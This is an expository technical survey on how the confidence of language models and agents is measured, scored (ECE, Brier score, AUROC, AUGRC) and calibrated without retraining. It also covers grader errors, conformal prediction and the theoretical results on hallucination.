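# Calibrating the confidence of language models and agents without retraining

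## What a language model's confidence is, and what counts as calibrating it without retraining

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can also give a probability, between 0 and 1, that its answer is right, and this is called its confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Most users cannot change how a company trained its model, so much of the research looks for ways to improve calibration without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine its output.

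A model's confidence can differ greatly from its accuracy. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents answered questions about land change from four decades of satellite imagery and gave a confidence with each answer. On the questions that needed a map, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a mean confidence of 0.91 but an accuracy of 66.1%. A planner who took that confidence at face value would have expected about one error in eleven answers, but about one in three was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident on the same kind of question, with a mean confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 78.8%.

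People usually check the answers a model gives with low confidence and accept the rest. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the model gpt-6-luna judged whether texts contained hallucinations (plausible but false statements). It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 65% of its decisions, and 77% of those were correct. Those decisions included 47% of all its errors, which a reviewer who checked only the less confident decisions would miss.

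Whoever is accountable for a result bears the consequences when the model is wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models as financial analysts in a synthetic folder of documents. On questions that chained five look-ups, with the evidence buried among irrelevant files, they were right between 38% and 71% of the time. Sánchez points out that the portfolio manager who signs is accountable for the answer, while the model faces no enforcement action. Several of the paper's conclusions depend on how its grader counts a match, so the percentages deserve less weight than the point about accountability.

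A good overall calibration score does not protect a user either, because calibration can vary by subject. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 exam questions from each of 20 medical specialties. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The study did not control for question difficulty, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a doctor who had learned to trust the models' confidence on skin disease would have trusted it too much on social and preventive medicine.

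### Where the number comes from

A model computes, at each step, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

Here *q* is the question, and the *w*'s are the *n* tokens of the answer in order. Long answers have low probabilities merely because they are long. For example, five tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *n*-th root, which gives 0.9 in this example (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

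On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, A to D, and that token's probability can be used directly as the model's confidence. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability is split among these wordings, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out. One method, P(True), avoids this problem by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is correct, and taking the probability of the token "true" as the confidence.

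Stated confidence is easier to get, because researchers can ask for it in the prompt. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 25 means a random guess among four options. Other researchers have models choose a phrase and convert it to a number. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) counted "very low" as 0, "medium" as 0.5 and "very high" as 1. In both formats, the stated confidence is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right when they express it. Stated confidences do show habits of expression, such as rounding. In *Confidence Calibration in Large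 Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidences from chat models without a reasoning stage were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. Rounding does little harm by itself, but it leaves few distinct levels for ranking answers.

A language model's confidence can be estimated from how often its repeated answers agree, without any number from the model. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Replies that mean the same thing are grouped, and the share in the largest group is the confidence. If 35 of 50 replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 replies per question and used another language model to group them where the wording varied. This method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, because it relies on variation between answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free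 Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models. All the extra answers agreed with the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, though these counts are small.

These sources can give very different numbers for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports on models that got only 16% to 29% of a set of ten-choice questions right. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was measured.

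The measures of confidence a user can obtain depend on their access to the model. Stated confidence and agreement require only the text of the replies, so anyone with an account can use them, although agreement multiplies the cost by the number of samples. Token probabilities require a provider that releases them, and many do not. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reviews text-only methods for this reason. It tested 24 of them on four models and found none that was best everywhere. Activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce a token, require access to the weights, which in practice means using an open-weight model or working at the company that developed the model.

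Surveys label these levels of access differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls text-only access black-box, access to limited further signals grey-box, and access to full internals white-box. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box, so a "white-box" method may require much less access in one survey than in the other.

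### What training does to confidence

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a vast body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The penalty on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and this penalty favours calibration. If the model puts 70% on its preferred answer to each of a class of two-way questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% cuts the penalty to 0.673.

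Nakkiran and colleagues, using the same 70 and 60 example, argue that pretraining should already capture such easy gains, at least where the model can predict from the question alone what it is likely to answer. Their experiments fit this argument. Across more than 650 evaluations, with confidence measured by agreement, pretrained models were well calibrated in nearly every case where they answered directly, without reasoning step by step.

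A pretrained model continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on example conversations and then typically reward replies that people prefer or that pass some check. This reward contains no term for accurate probabilities. Suppose again that one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none. A model that gives the better answer with probability *p* earns 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1. If training fully maximizes this reward, the model gives the same answer every time, so token probability and agreement climb towards 100% while accuracy stays at 60%.

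Training on human feedback can also raise a model's stated confidence. This training uses a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which replies people prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high and low confidence scores at random to otherwise identical answers. The reward models rated the copy with the high confidence score higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. The results show that the mechanism exists, but the models were small and date from 2024, so they don't establish how large the effect is in current models.

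Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Developers who choose among finished models by benchmark score therefore add to the pressure to guess.

Across six open-weight models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training widened the average gap between token-level confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Overconfidence is common after post-training, but recent results suggest that it is avoidable. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models of June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the July leaders, was within 0.1 point of its accuracy. This result covers only one image task, and developers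 publish little to compare it with. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families.

### What counts as "without retraining"

A method calibrates without retraining if it changes none of the model's weights. These methods vary a good deal in what they require.

| What the method needs | Typical step | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
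| Nothing extra | Ask for a probability in the same reply, or word the request differently | Text |
| More computation | Draw several answers and count how many agree | Text |
| A few labelled examples | Fit a correction on questions with known answers | Text or token probabilities |
| Internal activations | Read or alter the numbers inside the network | Weights |

Some calibration methods come close to retraining. One is to fit a temperature, *T*, on questions with known answers, then divide the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by *T* before turning them into probabilities. If the model gives two options 90% and 10%, a *T* of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. Only *T* is fitted, and it is outside the network, so the model stays frozen. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* objects that such corrections add from outside a property that a better-designed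 system could have built in. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it does not help people who have to use the model today.

A small classifier that reads the activations and predicts whether the answer is right also leaves the language model unchanged, so training one doesn't count as retraining the model. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), however, lists SAPLMA, a classifier of this kind, under fine-tuning, next to methods that train additions to the language model itself. Those additions change what the model writes, so training them does count as retraining.

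Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), one direction in activation space carries a well-calibrated signal of the model's accuracy, and another, almost at right angles to it, carries the confidence the model states. The paper's method reads the accuracy signal and adjusts the stated confidence to match. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports large gains from manipulating just ten internal components. Steering counts as calibration without retraining because it leaves the stored weights unchanged, and switching it off restores the original model. It requires access to the activations, so people who have only the model's text output cannot use it.

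Updating a system's weights as it works through new cases counts as retraining, however small each update. An agent can still write notes and reread them later without being retrained, because the notes change only its input.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in finishing a task

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine and reading their results. Its confidence that it will finish the task is a forecast that has to account for whatever it will encounter along the way, unlike confidence in an answer it has already written. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, stress that some of the uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, which a model cannot gauge by examining itself.

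Knowing the confidence in each step is not enough to work out the chance of finishing a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step fails, and the model has perfectly calibrated 95% confidence in each step. The task succeeds about 60% of the time if the failures are independent, 95% if they all occur in the same runs, and 50% if no two occur in the same run. Real steps build on the output of earlier ones, and Lin and colleagues found that errors in recorded runs depend on one another.

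Forecasts of this kind can be far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. On the 87 that passed an audit, its mean forecast was 0.617, and it solved nine. It did not solve the only one it had rated at 90%. Solving nine open conjectures is a considerable result, but the forecasts implied about 54. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems than for estimating the chance of success, since the model solved those it rated 75% or higher at about three times the rate of the rest.

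Uncertainty about an answer or a task is epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, so more information would remove it. For example, a model may be unsure of the birthday of someone who rarely appears in print. Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from the question or the world itself, so more facts would not remove it. This happens when a user asks for "the best route" without saying whether they are driving or walking.

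### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet. Checking whether a given product meets them requires measurement.

Most of the measurements come from question-answering experiments, which are easy to repeat and let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the request. But each answer is either right or wrong, so one answer can't show that a confidence of 0.8 was mistaken. Calibration can be measured only over groups of answers, and the result depends on which questions are included. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and Meyer and colleagues had to audit theirs.

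Tests against a computed correct answer avoid this difficulty. If researchers construct the problem, for example by drawing balls from urns of known composition, they can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate the exact probability the model should report. They can then score a single reply against it. The results may not carry over to questions where nobody can calculate the probabilities.

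Forecasting backtests use real events whose outcomes are already known but came after the model's training data ends. The uncertainty in these questions is closer to what people face in practice. However, a single later news article in the search results can spoil a question by revealing the outcome. Twenty questions about one election also provide far less evidence than twenty independent ones.

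Studies of agent runs measure confidence in settings where mistakes accumulate and cost money. These runs are expensive and can produce few successes. For example, the ranking result of Khaitan and colleagues is based on nine solved problems, several of which share a method of proof.

Public scoreboards test released models on the same questions with the same prompt. This helps buyers choose a model but reveals little about why the models differ. *ConfidenceBench* compares 15 models on 200 private questions. Keeping the questions private keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

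## How calibration is scored

The usual measures of calibration use two numbers for each answer: the model's confidence in it, and a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong. For an agent, the "answer" can be the outcome of a whole task. The measures combine these numbers in different ways, so which of two models scores better can depend on the measure.

Ten invented answers are enough to show how each measure works. A model gave five of them 90% confidence and the other five 60%.

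| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

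$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\bigr|$$

The fraction is the share of all *N* answers that fall in bin *k*. For the ten answers, ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average.

ECE ignores the direction of the error, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap, the mean confidence minus the accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. In this example the gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, the same as the ECE, because the model is overconfident in both groups. If it were overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, the errors would partly cancel in the signed gap but not in the ECE.

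### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *c* and its verdict *y*:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The ten answers score (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who gives 50% to everything scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

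Grouping the answers by confidence splits the score into three parts, as *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a\,(1 - \bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here *a* is the accuracy in each group, and *a* with a bar is the overall accuracy, 0.6 in the example. The calibration part resembles ECE with squared gaps, and comes to 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. Both groups are 0.2 away, so it is 0.2² = 0.04. It lowers the score because confidence that separates better answers from worse ones is useful. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The sum is 0.025 −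 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before. Statisticians often call the calibration part "reliability", although a lower value is better. The split is exact only when all answers in a group have the same confidence.

The uncertainty part is also the Brier score of a model whose confidence in every answer equals the average accuracy. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore counts a forecast as useful only if its resolution is larger than its calibration part. For the ten answers, resolution is only slightly larger.

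The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability *p* but reports *r*. The expected score is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term before it is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises this to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30.

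Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the score were the unsquared distance between confidence and verdict, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. ECE is not proper either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push it towards zero by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The logarithmic penalty that developers use in pretraining is strictly proper. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts as the Brier score.

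Researchers compare scores to choose between prompts and corrections, although the frozen model itself does not adjust its answers to improve its score. When two methods assign confidence to the same answers, the one with the lower expected Brier score has the lower mean squared error relative to the true probabilities, but a lower ECE does not guarantee this.

Forecasting researchers sometimes convert the Brier score to a scale on which higher is better. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses the Brier Index, which Kucinskas and colleagues proposed the same year:

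$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}}\bigr)$$

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who gives 50% to everything gets 50. The ten answers get 53. When forecasters have answered the same questions, the index ranks them the same way the Brier score does.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

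$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Six of the ten answers were right and four were wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, including ties. A strictly increasing recalibration preserves both, so it can't change AUROC. For example, changing 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 makes the ten answers perfectly calibrated. ECE falls from 0.15 to 0, and the Brier score falls by exactly its calibration part, from 0.225 to 0.20, while AUROC stays at 0.71. Changing both values to 0.6 would also bring ECE to 0, but that change is not strictly increasing, so every pair would become a tie and AUROC would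 drop to 0.5.

AUROC does not give a user the error rate to expect after setting the doubtful answers aside. A risk–coverage curve does. A system keeps only the answers whose confidence is at least some threshold *t*, and researchers compute two numbers for each threshold:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{answers kept}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\text{wrong answers kept}}{\text{answers kept}}$$

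Keeping all ten answers gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. Keeping only those with a confidence of 0.9 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk.

Researchers often compare methods by the area under the curve, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. If a system gives ten answers with different confidences and the most confident one is wrong, the risk is 100% when the system keeps one answer, at least 50% when it keeps two, and so on. That error adds 0.29 to the area, while an error in the least confident answer adds 0.01.

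Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the wrong answers kept by all the answers, including those the system set aside. An error at the top then adds 0.10 and one at the bottom still adds 0.01. The result depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods for image classifiers on six datasets. Switching from an older measure to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. On one dataset, the most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the older measure gave the most weight to faults in the labels. The tests did not include language models, but the calculation is the same for any confidence score.

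### Why one score is not enough

The model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, all of which comes from the uncertainty term.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two hypothetical models that ECE ranks in the wrong order. Model A is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence. Model B is right 80% of the time and gives its right answers 95% confidence and its wrong ones 60%. Model A has an ECE of 0 and Model B has 0.16, although only Model B's confidence helps a user find the errors. The Brier score ranks Model B ahead, with 0.074 to Model A's 0.09.

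The Brier score can also favour confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose another model is also right 70% of the time, and gives 100% to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 95% would catch every error. But its Brier score is 0.243, worse than the 0.21 of the model that always gives 70%. Recalibration could fix the overconfident model completely but not improve the constant one.

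### Bins, sample size and crowded confidence

ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and 70% of the answers in each half are right. Two bins give an ECE of 0.2, but a single bin gives 0, because the overconfidence in one half cancels the underconfidence in the other.

The choice of bins also changes the ECE in real results. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) scored GPT-5.2's stated confidence on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that held equal numbers of answers. The paper compared ways of asking for confidence, and their ranking was the same with 10, 15 or 20 bins. However, Lin and colleagues cite work in which the choice of bins changed the ranking of methods.

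Researchers deal with the choice of bins in two main ways. Some let the data determine the number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, a procedure that adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Others report several versions of the score and check whether the conclusion holds. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does this with bins of equal width, bins with equal numbers of predictions, several bin counts, and SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

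Small samples inflate ECE. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers 70% confidence, the average gap by chance is 0.11. With a thousand answers, it is about 0.01. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured this effect by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from a test of 771 items. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The spread at 500 is probably too small, because subsets that large share most of their items. With 50 items, two models whose ECEs differ by 0.04 may be equally well calibrated.

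Stated confidence also tends to cluster at a few high values. In Dai and Wang's tests of six models, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. With most bins nearly empty, the ECE is mostly the gap between confidence and accuracy at one value. A threshold also can't separate answers that share the same value, so a user who wants to keep only the safest third of Gemini's answers can't pick them by stated confidence.

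These figures need some caution because they are not all consistent. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but it could not have been higher than about 0.64 on any of the three tests, because Gemini gave so many answers a confidence of 100 and was only slightly more accurate on those than overall. The clustering at 100 is more believable, since it matches the preference for round numbers that other researchers have found.

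Crowded confidence scores are easiest to miss when a model gets most answers right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can then give a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 98% confidence has an ECE of only 0.03, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

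### Errors by the grader

All these measures assume that the answers were graded correctly. This is usually safe for multiple-choice questions. For free-text answers, a program or another language model must decide whether each answer matches the key, and its mistakes can look like bad calibration. If the grader rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is right 90% of the time and gives 90% confidence will appear to be right only 81% of the time.

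A grading fault overturned one of Cacioli's main results. The study scored the token probabilities of four small open-weight models on trivia questions, and its early versions reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. The grader compared the text of each answer with a list of accepted answers. People checked 1,200 of its verdicts and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed when the correct answer was part of a longer sentence. After a correction, the measured accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, which moved it from first place to third. The reported pattern weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers that the new grader rejected were correct.

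Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that if the grader's errors are independent of the confidence scores, they pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. But if the errors and the scores share a cause, some methods will look better than they are.

Answer length can bias both the confidence score and the grade. Long answers have low probabilities, and graders that count overlapping words also tend to mark them down because the extra words don't appear in the reference answer. When a correct but wordy answer gets low confidence and is graded wrong, the evaluation credits the confidence method with detecting an error that the model didn't make.

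Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four models and four datasets, and found that changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. They also tried using answer length alone as the measure of uncertainty. It competed well with the eight methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model judges.

Santilli and colleagues recommend the language-model judges because they agreed most closely with human markers in a check of 450 answers, each marked by four people. But the tests covered only questions with a single short answer, and if the same model supplies both the confidence and the verdict, its errors in the two may again be correlated. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand is the safest protection, and it would have caught the fault in Cacioli's grader.

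### Comparing models of different accuracy

A Brier score mixes the quality of the confidence with the accuracy of the answers. A model that always gives its own average accuracy *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. The more accurate model scores much better, though neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A less accurate model can also score better than a more accurate one. A model that guesses among four options and gives 25% each time scores 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as a baseline, and this is better than the 0.21 of the model with 70% accuracy. Reporting the three parts of the score separately reveals such cases.

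AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure accuracy. In Cacioli's corrected results, the base version of Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.847 and Gemma-2-9B had 0.760. Dropping the less confident half of each model's answers raised Llama's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama's confidence was more informative and its accuracy rose more, but Gemma's remaining answers were still more accurate.

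Some researchers try to remove the effect of accuracy by borrowing from psychology. Dai and Wang use meta-d′, a measure from signal detection theory, to compare how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task. Cacioli objects that this comparison needs a task with two possible responses. With free-text answers, both quantities are computed from the same confidence and correctness data, so their ratio ends up near 1 for any model. Cacioli instead measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right, as a share of the total uncertainty. This is 0 when confidence is uninformative, and 0.13 for the ten answers in the table. It ranked the four models in Cacioli's data in the same order as AUROC, so its practical advantage is still unproven.

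Scores are also comparable only when they come from the same questions. In Murphy's forecasting tests, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. Murphy's own agent had a Brier Index of 73.3 and Grok 4.20 had 70.5, but Grok answered only one of the two sets of questions. On the questions both answered, the difference shrank from 2.8 points to 1.4, too small to distinguish from chance.

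Leaving out refusals causes a similar problem, because a model that declines the hardest questions is scored on an easier test than models that answer them. To avoid this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence.

### Choosing a score

| Practical question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| When the model gives 80%, is it right 80% of the time? | ECE, with the number of answers and more than one choice of bins |
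| Is its confidence too high or too low overall? | Signed gap |
| Which answers should a person check first? | AUROC |
| If people check the least confident 20%, how many errors remain in the rest? | Risk at 80% coverage |
| Which method gives the best probabilities for the same answers? | Brier score, split into its parts |
| How does a forecaster compare with giving 50% to everything? | Brier Index |
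| Which model lets the fewest errors through, averaged over all thresholds? | AUGRC |

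## What has been proved about guarantees, guessing and hallucination

Conformal prediction provably guarantees how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one. Other proofs establish a minimum rate at which newly pretrained models produce falsehoods, and show why the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

### Answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction takes any confidence score from a frozen model, however badly calibrated, and uses labelled examples to turn it into a set of answers. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

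1. Collect *n* questions with known answers that played no part in building the model or the score.
2. For each question, compute how poorly the right answer fits, for example as 1 minus the model's confidence in it.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest, and take the score at position *k* as the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

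The position is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set then contains every answer in which the model has at least 15% confidence. If the model gives the four options of a new question 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 95%, the set contains only that one.

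The proof ranks the score of the new question's right answer among the other 99 scores. If all 100 questions come from the same source in random order, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, leaving ties aside. The set misses the right answer only when the new score is among the ten largest, which happens 10% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is uninformative, but the sets must then contain most of the options. With fewer than nine examples, *k* is larger than *n*, and the method has to return every option.

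The assumption about order, called exchangeability, is that every ordering of the 100 questions is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy it, but ordinary use can easily break it. A hospital might set the threshold on exam questions and then let doctors ask about real patients. A provider might replace the model without changing its name, or users might learn to send only the questions they find hard. The steps of an agent's run also violate the assumption, because each step depends on the ones before it.

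Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and their sets always contain the right answer, while sets for the 20% that are hard contain it only half the time. The overall rate is 0.8 + 0.1 = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds despite the much lower rate on hard questions. A separate threshold for each known type of question helps if there are enough labelled examples of each. The guarantee is also an average over possible samples of labelled examples. With 99 examples, the true rate for a given threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%, and with 999 the standard deviation is about 1 point.

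Free text has no fixed list of options, so researchers have had to adapt conformal prediction. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a reply into separate claims, score each claim, and delete those below a cutoff. For each labelled reply, they find the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are correct, then use the conformal rule to choose the final cutoff from these values. On biographies, factual questions and mathematics problems, they could guarantee that 80% to 90% of replies were free of errors while keeping most of the original text. Deleting claims makes a reply less specific and can leave it empty, and an empty reply still counts as free of errors. Robotics researchers use conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

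### Facts that appear once in the training data

Conformal prediction limits errors after a model has been built. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study how many errors to expect from pretraining itself. Their result is about base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

The setting is as favourable as possible. All the training documents are true, each contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, so the model can't learn a rule that lets it work out facts it hasn't seen, as it can with arithmetic.

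Calibration has an unusual meaning here, because it concerns how often the model generates statements rather than a confidence attached to each answer. A model is calibrated if, for any given probability, the statements it generates with that probability make up the same combined share of its output as they do of real text.

Some facts in future documents will be missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala estimate how many by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a method I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. A fact seen once would have been new if its document had come last, and in a random order every document is equally likely to come last. If half of the training documents contain a fact found in no other document, about half of future documents will contain a new fact.

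A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability for statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all the plausible ones are false, since a person had one lunch last Tuesday but could have had thousands of others. Most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over training sets of *n* documents,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share of facts seen once} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

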